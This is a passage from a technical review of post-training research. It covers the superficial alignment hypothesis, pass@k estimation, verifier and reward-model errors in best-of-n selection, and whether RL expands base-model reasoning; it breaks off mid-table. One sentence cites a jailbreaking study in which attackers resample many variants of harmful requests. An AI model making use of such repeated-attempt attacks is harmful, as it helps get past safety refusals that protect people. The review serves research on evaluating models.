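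In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) compared the two kinds of measurement on the same models. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The first copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging instructions from *LIMA*, it preferred the first copy's answer in 84.4% of cases and the second's in 0.24%. This is probably because the GSM8K solutions are written as a terse chain of sub-questions with marker symbols before the final number. But on multi-step factual questions, the same judge preferred the more accurate model.

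Length has a strong effect on human judges too. In *JudgmentBench (2026)*, people compared pairs of generated texts. One text in each pair was designed to be better and was nearly always longer, and people chose it 70.3% of the time. When the same people saw the same pairs with the lengths reversed, the figure fell to 43.7%. Shortening a text can also remove useful content, so the drop can't be attributed to length alone. Research summarised in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards (2026)* found that raters also tend to favour answers that agree with the user and to overestimate how factual assertive answers are.

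*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cleaner comparison, because all its models came from one base model. Ten AI agents each post-trained a copy, and visitors to a website asked their own questions and voted between two anonymous answers. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that had a winner. The model with the best score on AIME 2026 came eighth of ten in the ratings, partly because it sometimes used up its whole word limit on reasoning that visitors could not see. Across the ten models, though, the ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with overall benchmark progress.

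A benchmark can also mistake style for ability, but in the opposite direction from a vote. Voters reward whatever they notice in the whole answer, whereas an automatic check grades only the final result and fails any correct answer it can't extract. One of the ten models scored 2.3% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test on which blind guessing gives 25%, because 1,504 of its 1,584 answers lacked the required last line. A test of the hypothesis therefore needs objective scoring and a way to tell formatting failures from wrong answers.

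### Scores that keep rising

Raghavendra and colleagues attempted this by fine-tuning base models from the Llama and Mistral families on growing sets of examples. If training only selected a format, scores should level off after a few hundred examples. Instead, they rose roughly as a power law:

P = a · D^(1/b)

where P is the score in per cent, D is the number of examples, and a and b are fitted constants. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The formula gives about 36% after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 (the measured score was 46.5%) and 62% after all 7,500. Each doubling of the data multiplies the score by about 1.09.

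The exact form of the curve is less certain than the rise, because each fit uses at most six dataset sizes and this one would exceed 100% beyond about 280,000 examples. The rise also depends on the task. For coding with the same model, b is 23.43, so going from 100 to 10,000 examples would raise the score only from about 33% to 40%, which is much closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

To find out what was improving, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept decreasing all the way to the full training set. This is good evidence against the prediction that a small set of examples is enough for any task. It is weaker evidence about where the ability came from, because a model might need thousands of examples to become reliable at a kind of reasoning it could already do occasionally.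 The test prompts also contained no worked examples, so the curves start from poorly elicited base models.

Fine-tuning can add facts. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 100 news events from after its pretraining cutoff, and its accuracy on two-step questions about them rose from 12% to 37%. A copy first fine-tuned to answer in steps reached 55%, and they concluded that such training helps a model absorb new knowledge. But that copy had started at 27%, so the two gains, 25 and 28 points, are nearly the same. The advantage was clearer when the researchers supplied each fact in the prompt, with gains of 22 and 44 points. These results are compatible with the hypothesis that a model learns its knowledge "almost entirely" in pretraining, but they rule out the stronger claim that post-training teaches only style.

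### Separating the shallow part

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. A language model processes text through a stack of layers that combine information from different positions. A final matrix W then converts the result, h, into a score for every possible next token, z = Wh. The researchers kept the base model's layers fixed and trained only a correction to the final matrix, so that the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They chose ΔW by distillation, bringing the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of the post-trained version. They reasoned that changing only the final matrix can restyle the output but cannot alter how the model relates one part of a text to another.

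| Llama-2 model | Maths (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B base with URIAL | 4.9% | 41% |
| 7B base with new last layer | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B chat | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B base with URIAL | 17.7% | 50% |
| 13B base with new last layer | 22.6% | 55% |
| 13B chat | 32.4% | 71% |

The new last layer removed toxic and unsafe answers as completely as full post-training did. Across the two model sizes, it recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rest is deeper knowledge. In one of their examples, a customer buys three kinds of pastry, and the base model adds the three unit prices but ignores the quantities. With the new last layer, it sets the problem out correctly but adds $204, $160 and $330 to get $894 instead of $694. The chat model gets the total right.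 Given the chat model's working, the base model would have written 8 instead of 6 as the first digit of the total. The token-by-token comparison in the URIAL study would count this as a single disagreement.

The method equates "superficial" with "in the last layer", which is doubtful for two reasons. First, the last layer is large. In Llama-2-7B it has about 131 million weights, far more than the adapters that change a model's behaviour throughout its layers. Second, a change in an earlier layer may only help the model use something it already represents.

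Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a case of this. He asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether statements were true, including statements with a negation. He also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. The probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models answered the negated ones badly. Post-training repaired their answers, mainly through weights in the middle layers. A correction limited to the last layer could have missed the repair, even though the information was there before post-training. Laubrock regards his results as largely consistent with the hypothesis, except that the change is not confined to the final stages of processing. The gap that Chen and colleagues measured is therefore an upper limit on what post-training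 taught in their experiment, since some of it may be better use of knowledge the base model already had.

### The length of the shortest program

Researchers had by then used "superficial" to mean few examples, few changed parameters, a short prompt or a shallow layer, and whether the hypothesis held could depend on which meaning they chose. Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a common measure, the number of bits of information someone must add to a model for it to reach a given score.

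They begin with a task T, which consists of possible inputs, the probability of each input and a rule for scoring outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length of the shortest computer program P that reaches it:

C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

For school word problems at 90% accuracy, this program would presumably be enormous, because it would have to understand English and do arithmetic without any help. The conditional version gives the program free access to a model's weights, θ:

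C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P, given θ) ≥ δ }

The difference C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ) is the information that the model contains about the task. This definition comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that, at a high δ, many useful tasks have a large C(T, δ) but a small C(T, δ | θ) when θ is a pretrained model.

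Nobody can compute these minimum lengths, so the researchers build actual programs in Python and measure them. Standard software libraries count as part of the machine and add nothing to the length. Each of the earlier kinds of evidence becomes a way of writing a program:

- A data program contains compressed training examples. When it runs, it unpacks them, fine-tunes the model on them and then answers the test questions.
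- An adapter program contains the finished numbers of an adapter such as LoRA, normally at 16 bits each, and attaches them to the model.
- A prompt program contains a compressed prompt, which it unpacks and places before each question.

The compression uses the language model itself, through a method called arithmetic coding. A token to which the model assigns probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, so more probable text takes fewer bits to store. For example, if a hypothetical prompt with two solved problems has 300 tokens, and the model assigns each a probability of one quarter, each token takes 2 bits and the prompt takes 600. As ordinary text, at four characters per token and eight bits per character, it would take 9,600 bits. The script that unpacks the prompt and runs the model takes 3,704 bits in the researchers' experiments, so the whole program would take 4,304 bits, or 538 bytes,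 most of it Python code.

By the same rule, a LoRA adapter with 3 million numbers counts as 48 million bits, or 6 megabytes, plus its script. TinyLoRA's total would also include the code that rebuilds its random grids, and that code would be much longer than the 13 numbers.

### What the programs achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured such programs for three open models, SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B. The tasks were GSM8K, English-to-French translation and IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions such as "do not use commas". With a minimal prompt, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A 4,358-bit program raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2%, and a program of about 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3 7B's BLEU score from 22.6 to 34.4.

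Prompt programs generally scored best at the shortest lengths, data programs in the middle and adapters at the longest, so the three traditions of evidence had covered different parts of one curve. Returns along the curve were uneven. For Olmo3 32B, a program of half a kilobyte produced more than 40 points, and making it about 275 times longer added 6.2 points.

This lets the researchers answer the power-law objection. Their definition includes the target score, so a short program may be enough to do a task fairly well, while doing it very well may take a long one. They also tested training only the last layer, which produced longer and less accurate programs than others they had. In their view, a change can be superficial without being in the last layer.

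Before post-training, Olmo3 7B scored at most 67.6% on GSM8K, which took a program of about 5 million bits (0.6 megabytes). Its best score on IFEval took about 3 megabytes. The pretrained SmolLM3 needed 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best GSM8K score, 58.4%. After post-training, SmolLM3 reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) barely improved either model's scores. The researchers describe pretraining as making strong performance possible and post-training as making it reachable with a short program.

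The 6.2 gigabytes probably overstates how long the program needs to be. SmolLM3 has about 3 billion weights, which take up roughly that much space at 16 bits each, so the program presumably contains a complete fine-tuned copy of the model. But the researchers estimate that all their maths training examples total about 30 million bits, or 4 megabytes. A program that stored those examples and repeated the training should reach the same score at less than a thousandth of the length. Even compared with that shorter program, post-training would have reduced the length needed by a factor of thousands.

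A shorter program after post-training also doesn't show that the model had the ability before. If post-training taught the model an entirely new skill, that skill would then be in the weights, and the program needed to use it would also become short. This could have happened here, because the post-training data for both models included training examples for GSM8K and IFEval. Vergara-Browne and colleagues point this out and ran two further tasks to check for it. Only the programs for the pretrained checkpoints provide evidence about the hypothesis itself.

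### How far the definition settles the question

Every measured length is an upper bound, because nobody can rule out a shorter program. The evidence can therefore support the hypothesis but can hardly count against it. Finding that a pretrained model needs megabytes to reach 90% shows only that the known methods need megabytes. The first half of the definition has a similar problem. It requires the task to be complex without the model, but the researchers have to assume this because they have no good way to estimate C(T, δ).

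The definition also has no agreed threshold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they know of no principled length at which adaptation stops being superficial, so they report the whole curve. A defender of the hypothesis can cite the 72.2% score reached with half a kilobyte, while a critic can reply that even their largest programs did not substantially improve on 78.4%, though post-training took the much smaller SmolLM3 to 82.8%. Both can accept all the measurements but disagree about how high a score must be before the model counts as having the capability.

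As with TinyLoRA, the program's length doesn't include the work of finding it, which for the maths adapters involved training on up to 395,000 examples. It doesn't include running time either, so even superhuman chess counts as a simple task. The chess program AlphaZero started from the rules alone and became superhuman by playing against itself, which means a fairly short program can reach that level without a pretrained model, given enough computing time. Similarly, a few kilobytes of code could set a language model to practise on problems that the code generates. If the model mastered them after a month of training, the program would still be short, and the result would count as coming from the original weights.

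## What does repeated sampling measure, and where does it stop being informative?

Repeated sampling tests a model without changing its weights. Suppose each answer to a problem has a chance p of being correct. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The pass@k of a benchmark, which some researchers call its coverage, is the average of this quantity over all the problems.

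### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p for a real model, so evaluators estimate pass@k from a sample. The obvious way is to draw n answers, count the c correct ones and substitute c/n for p. With 2 correct answers out of 10, this gives a pass@5 of 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* points out that this method gives results that are too low on average. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p rises, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate by more than an equally lucky one raises it. If p really is 0.2, the estimates from many separate sets of ten answers average about 0.59, while the true pass@5 is 0.67. The paper uses a different formula:

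pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The result is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n include at least one correct answer. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the same interpretation. In the example, 56 of the 252 ways to choose five answers from ten leave out both correct answers, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.778.

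This formula is unbiased because any k of the n answers are a fair trial of k attempts, but individual estimates can still be wrong. If p is 0.2, then 0.778 is too high, and the cruder method is exact on this draw. But 38% of the time, ten answers will contain one success or none, and the formula will give 0.5 or 0, which are too low. These errors tend to cancel over a benchmark with many problems, whereas the downward bias of the cruder method does not. The formula also needs n to be at least k. When n equals k, it can only return 0 or 1 for each problem, so it helps to draw more answers than the largest k of interest.

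### Why the curve rises so slowly

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 answers per problem on tasks in mathematics and programming. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of the competitive programming problems in a collection called CodeContests with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. Coverage often rose by a similar amount each time the number of attempts grew tenfold, and for most models and tasks the researchers could fit it with the formula

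coverage ≈ exp(a · kᵇ), with a and b both negative

Curves for models in the same family had about the same shape on a logarithmic scale and differed mainly in where they started. A weaker model therefore needed a roughly constant multiple of the attempts a stronger one needed.

The formula says that −log(coverage) falls as a power of k, which is puzzling. For a single problem, −log(pass@k) is close to (1 − p)ᵏ once k is large, and that falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that individual problems do follow the exponential. The slow rise comes from averaging over problems of very different difficulty. A made-up benchmark of four problems shows the effect:

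| Attempts | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.0005 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% | 14% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 36% |
| 100 | 100% | 99% | 39% | 5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 39% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99.8% |

Each problem goes from mostly unsolved to almost always solved within about two rows, but the number of samples at which this happens differs between problems. The average solve rate rises 22 to 25 points with each tenfold increase in samples until the hardest problem is almost always solved.

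Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Under mild conditions, −log(pass@k) falls like k⁻ᵇ for large k exactly when the density of problems with success rate p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero. For example, if success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, b is 1 and the share of failures after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). If b is below 1, problems pile up near zero and pass@k rises more slowly. In an earlier study of jailbreaking, in which attackers try many variations of a harmful request, success against most models followed a power law, but success against Llama 3 8B rose faster. The theory explains this exception, since all 159 requests worked on that model within the sampling budget, leaving no cluster of near-impossible requests to slow the rise.

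The shape of the curve therefore depends on the mix of problems as much as on the model. Extrapolation is also risky, because the far end of the curve depends on the problems with no observed successes. Schaeffer and colleagues forecast it by fitting a distribution to the measured success rates and treating each unsolved problem as having a rate below 1/n. On synthetic data, this method recovered the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting the curve directly. But if some unsolved problems are much harder than the fitted distribution implies, the curve will level off at a point that cannot be predicted from the earlier data. Brown and colleagues found no successes on CodeContests for any of the Pythia models, a family of small base models, even after 10,000 attempts per problem.

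### Picking an answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k samples contains a correct answer. To use that answer, a person still has to pick it out, and two methods are common. Majority voting returns the most frequent final answer, and best-of-n returns the answer that a verifier or reward model ranks highest.

Suppose a model attempts an AIME problem ten times and gives the correct answer, 204, twice. It gives 240 four times and four other wrong answers once each. Pass@10 counts the problem as solved. Majority voting returns 240. Best-of-10 returns 204 only if the scorer ranks one of the two correct solutions above all eight wrong ones.

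With more samples, majority voting settles on the answer the model gives most often. A 30% success rate is enough if the wrong answers are scattered, but if one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time, more votes will drive accuracy on that problem from 30% towards zero. Majority voting therefore measures whether the correct answer is the model's most common answer, and rare successes don't improve its accuracy.

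Brown and colleagues measured the difference on 128 MATH problems with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model. Coverage rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. They also selected answers by majority vote, by reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. The largest accuracy gain from any of these methods over the same range was less than one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

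Best-of-n matches pass@n only when the verifier is perfect. A checker for formal proofs comes close, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows. Tests for computer programs are less reliable. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source software, Brown and colleagues raised the share of issues that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, judging each fix by the software's own tests. But 11.3% of the issues had tests that could pass on one run and fail on the next with the same code, so more attempts meant more chances of a lucky pass. Tests can also reject correct solutions. For 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that Brown and colleagues could check, the tests rejected at least one solution that the collection itself lists as correct. These errors also distort pass@k, since it relies on the same check.

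### When the verifier makes mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until an answer passes, the chance that this answer is correct is

P(correct | accepted) = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes, but they do not make an accepted answer more likely to be correct, because the number of attempts does not appear in the formula. If f is 2%, 98% of accepted answers are correct for a problem that the model solves half the time, but only 34% are correct for a problem it solves 1% of the time.

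Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested this on HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python tasks. They let each model resample until its program passed the benchmark's original tests, then checked that program against a much larger set of hidden tests. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more often its accepted programs were wrong. For several of the models, accuracy among accepted programs was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt, so no number of attempts could have matched GPT-4o using those tests to select programs. This problem would not have shown up in HumanEval's standard score, which uses the same tests to pick the program and to grade it.

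They also gave each correct program a value of 1 and each accepted but wrong program a penalty between 0 and 8. With no penalty, the curve flattens as attempts increase. With a penalty, it can turn downwards, because easy problems pass early and later acceptances come mostly from harder problems, where more of the accepted programs are wrong. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even though the calculation included no penalty for making more attempts. For some weak models, the best number was zero when the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one.

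Accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows if best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer instead of the first one that passes. Suppose one in 1,000 samples is a wrong answer that the reward model scores above every correct one. Such an answer will appear in about 1% of sets of 10 samples and 63% of sets of 1,000, and best-of-n will return it every time it appears.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, observed this on GSM8K with several language models and a general-purpose reward model. As N grew, accuracy at first rose and then declined, while the reward model's scores for the selected answers went up. They also prove a bound on how far best-of-N can fall short of a better way of answering. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

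C / N + ε · √N

where C measures how rare the better answers are in the model's own output, and ε is the reward model's typical error on that output. The first term shrinks as more samples make a good answer more likely to appear. The second grows as they also bring in more answers that the reward model misjudges. The N that balances the two is roughly proportional to (C/ε)^(2/3), so halving the error raises it by a factor of only about 1.6. They constructed cases where the growing term is unavoidable for best-of-N, and designed another selection rule that limits how strongly it favours high scores and so does not keep losing accuracy as N rises.

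The flat curves in the MATH experiment thus reflect the selectors as well as the model. Voting and one particular reward model could not find the rare correct answers, but a better verifier might have found more of them.

### How far best-of-n moves the model

Even with a perfect scorer, best-of-n can only choose among answers that the model writes, which limits how much it can change the distribution of the model's output. This change is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over best-of-n's output, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer is under best-of-n than under the model alone. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

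To calculate it, rank all possible answers by score, and let u be the position of an answer in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. The highest of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log u under that density is −1/n. The divergence is therefore

log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,024, it is only 5.93.

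Many papers treated this formula as the exact divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. The calculation assumes that each answer is so improbable that samples almost never repeat. If there are only two equally likely answers, best-of-n returns the better one almost every time even at modest n. The divergence then never exceeds log 2 (0.69 nats), while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

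Their formula for the probability of each answer under best-of-n also implies that no answer can become more than n times as likely. With a perfect verifier, best-of-16 raises a 5% success rate to 56%, but it raises a success rate of one in a million to at most 16 in a million. Best-of-n can make use of an ability only if the model already shows it about once in n attempts.

### Lucky guesses and missing successes

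The top of a pass@k curve can overstate what a model can do, partly because random guesses often succeed at large k. Uniform guessing on AIME has a pass@1,024 of 64%, or about 19 of the 30 problems. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing reaches 99% by k = 16. Formal proofs and long programs are much harder to guess.

These figures are only a rough floor, because a language model doesn't guess uniformly. It may favor plausible answers or keep repeating the same wrong one. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers, so guessing probably explains part of the improvement Brown and colleagues found in Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards. It solved 0.27% of their MATH problems with one attempt and 57% with 10,000.

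Reading the solutions helps to distinguish guesses from valid reasoning. Brown and colleagues graded 105 GSM8K solutions in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reached the listed answer, and judged the reasoning valid in 96. That is reassuring for this model, but GSM8K is easy, and only 15 of the solutions came from problems that the model solved less than 10% of the time. Three of those 15 came from a problem whose listed answer was wrong. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so the weaker 8B model had the higher pass@10,000 on this problem.

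*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) explains why large k is so vulnerable to lucky answers. It defines Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ, and shows that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds:

pass@k = ∫ Cover@τ · k(1 − τ)ᵏ⁻¹ dτ, with τ running from 0 to 1

The average threshold under these weights is 1/(k + 1). At k = 1,024, that is about 0.1%, the same rate at which uniform guessing gets an AIME answer right. As k grows without limit, pass@k approaches the share of problems with any nonzero chance of success, which for an unrestricted softmax is nearly all of them. Reporting Cover@τ at a threshold well above the guessing rate excludes problems the model solves only about as often as guessing would, but it requires enough samples to estimate the success rate on each problem.

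The opposite mistake is to treat a problem with no observed successes as impossible for the model. If 128 attempts all fail, the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the p for which

(1 − p)¹²⁸ = 0.05

If a model fails a problem on all 128 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 2.3%. After n failures and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n, so 1,024 failures still allow a rate of about 0.3%, and 10,000 allow 0.03%. A model with a 2.3% success rate would have about a 50% chance of solving the problem within 30 more attempts.

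The bound applies to a problem chosen in advance. It is too tight for problems picked from a benchmark because they had no successes. If a model solves each of 500 problems 2% of the time, about 38 of them would show no success in 128 attempts by chance. An evaluator who wants to show that the model can't solve those 38 needs to sample them again.

### When pass@k predicts the results of training

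GRPO needs occasional successes to learn from, so pass@k before training ought to say something about what RL can achieve. The theory is clearest for best-of-N. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a model's coverage profile as

Cov(N) = P[π(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N]

where x is a prompt, q is the model, and y is an answer drawn from a distribution of good answers π. This is the share of good answers that the model makes at least N times too rare. They prove that with about N samples and a perfect verifier, the shortfall of best-of-N is proportional to this share, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed.

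In Chen and colleagues' experiments on a graph-reasoning task, the model's KL divergence from the training distribution kept falling, while its coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted pass@N better at large N. An average such as KL divergence can improve while a few good answers become much too rare. But the result doesn't carry over directly to RL, because they say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for methods like GRPO. Nobody can compute the coverage profile for a real language model, since π is unknown, so pass@k is the practical substitute.

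Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested the substitute directly in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*. They fine-tuned many versions of two instruction-tuned models, trained each version further with GRPO, and asked which measurement taken before RL best predicted the order of the final pass@1 scores on seven mathematics benchmarks. They estimated pass@64 from 256 answers per problem. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the measurement predicted the order perfectly.

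| What differed between versions | Starting model | Predicted from pass@1 | Predicted from pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of SFT data and number of passes | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount of SFT data and number of passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of SFT examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | 0.98 |

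Repeating the same SFT data many times, or choosing only short examples, could raise a model's pass@1 before RL and still leave it with less to gain from RL. Pass@64 reflected much of that difference, but this result applies only to ranking versions of one model that all go through the same RL procedure. Predicting the scores themselves was harder in one of the four comparisons, where pass@64 explained 57% of the variation on average, with a wide margin of error. The method was also of little use for Qwen3-4B, because its versions all ended up with similar scores.

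A base model's pass@k can predict how well the model will do after RL without setting an upper limit on it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a base model with 1 billion parameters from scratch and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved along the way. Checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher one afterwards, yet RL applied directly to a checkpoint raised both its pass@1 and its pass@32 on GSM8K. One early checkpoint went from about 2% to 18% on pass@1. If base pass@32 had been a limit on what RL could reach, pass@32 could not have risen. The contrast is less clear-cut because the researchers tested the base checkpoints with eight worked examples and the trained ones with none, and because some RL runs on the earliest checkpoints failed to improve at all.

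The same thing can happen at much larger k. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that RL on mathematics problems improved Qwen3-14B-Base on BoxNet, a planning puzzle outside its RL training data, from 3.8% to 9.9% on pass@1 and from 34% to 51% on pass@1,024. On mathematics benchmarks, they more often saw pass@1,024 fall. They argue that pass@1,024 can rise or fall without RL creating or destroying a way of solving problems, because pass@k at large k depends heavily on problems with very low success rates. A problem with a success rate of 1 in 4,096 has a pass@1,024 of 22%, which rises to 92% if training makes the same kind of solution ten times as common.

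RL depends on successes turning up during training, and a held-out test can miss them. Qu fine-tuned three small models on two operations on strings of digits, never mixing the two in one problem, and then applied GRPO to mixed problems. Before RL, none of the models solved any of 150 held-out problems in 64 attempts each. The two Qwen models learned nothing from RL, but Gemma-3-1B reached an average pass@1 of 48% over three runs.

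The training logs suggest why. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of the 6 only once, its success rate was about 1 in 21,000, and at that rate a held-out test with 9,600 total attempts would more often than not have no successes. RL can use such rare successes because it samples across thousands of problems, and what the model learns from one can help with the rest. To forecast whether RL will get started, it is therefore more useful to sample the training problems, with the decoding settings and roughly the total number of attempts planned for training, than to measure pass@k on a small test set.

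## Do base models overtake RL-trained models when both get many attempts?

On the sharpening view, RLVR moves probability towards answers the base model could already write and adds no new ones. If so, a base model with enough attempts should solve every problem that its RL-trained version solves. The debate over this view began in April 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, in which Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k curves for many models before and after RLVR. The RL-trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the models they were trained from caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and usually went ahead.

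Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and a base model solves one 50% of the time and the other 2% of the time. If RL raises the first rate to 95% but lowers the second to zero, the RL-trained model will lead on the first attempt but fall behind when both models get many attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | RL-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.0% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 49.9% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
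| 4 | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 63.8% | 50.0% |
| 128 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The crossover comes at four attempts. The RL-trained model almost always solves the first problem and never solves the second, so extra attempts hardly help it, while the base model keeps improving. The crossover is a weak indicator of how rare the successes lost in RL training were. If the base model solved the second problem only 0.2% of the time, the crossover would move from four attempts to just seven.

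### The case for sharpening

Yue and colleagues use pass@k at large k to measure what they call a model's reasoning boundary. They argue that if RL taught new ways of reasoning, the trained model should solve problems that the base model fails even after many attempts. RL has done something like this in Go, where AlphaGo found moves that surprised expert players.

Yue and colleagues give two reasons why language models may differ from Go programs. First, there are vastly more possible texts than possible Go games, so a model that wrote at random would almost never earn a reward. Second, RL works on a language model only because pretraining has already made sensible answers likely. Pretraining also keeps the search close to what the model already writes, since most departures from it are nonsense and earn nothing. On the study's web page, they roughly estimate that RL might find a correct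 answer that the model gives once in 10,000 or 100,000 attempts if it draws millions of samples, but is very unlikely to find one that the model gives once in 10 billion.

Only the mathematics experiments compared RL-trained models with base models in the strict sense. They compared five base models with RL-trained versions that other groups had released: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The code experiments started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which is instruction-tuned, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The vision experiment started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had also been fine-tuned.

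Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, choosing each token from the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Most answers could be up to 16,384 tokens long. Each model made between 128 and 1,024 attempts at each mathematics problem, depending on the benchmark. The prompts contained no worked examples and were normally the ones used in RL training. This choice of prompts favours the RL-trained models, and the base models often produced badly formatted or meaningless replies. That disadvantage makes the base models' lead after many attempts more striking, but it also means that some of the RL-trained models' lead on the first attempt must come from the format.

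On Minerva, a set of 272 science and mathematics questions, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL-trained version with 128 attempts per question (k = 128). On AIME 2024, two stronger RL-trained models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind as k grew. Results on code followed the same pattern, which matters because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

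Yue and colleagues claim less than their paper's title might suggest. On the web page, they say they do not claim that RL can never take a model beyond its base, and that larger models or more training data could change the result. In a NeurIPS 2025 talk, they also stated the main finding more cautiously, saying that RL-trained models do not surpass their base models at large k. They reported that this held in a preliminary test of Magistral-medium, a much stronger RL-trained model.

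### How coverage changes during training

Comparing models released by different groups leaves many things uncontrolled, so Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves with six RL algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO). They used 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH and sampled eight answers each time a problem came up in training. All six algorithms reward correct answers, but they differ in the baseline they compare each score with and in how they limit updates.

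On 821 held-out problems, the base model had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1%. The RL algorithms gave similar results, raising pass@1 to between 23.8% and 28.1%. If the base model's pass@256 is the most that sharpening could achieve on one attempt, RL closed less than a third of the gap between the base model's pass@1 and that limit.

At this point the base model had not clearly overtaken the RL-trained models. Their pass@256 on the held-out problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. Three of the six scored slightly above the base model on those problems, and all six did on MATH-500. Clearer losses appeared when Yue and colleagues continued the GRPO run.

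| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
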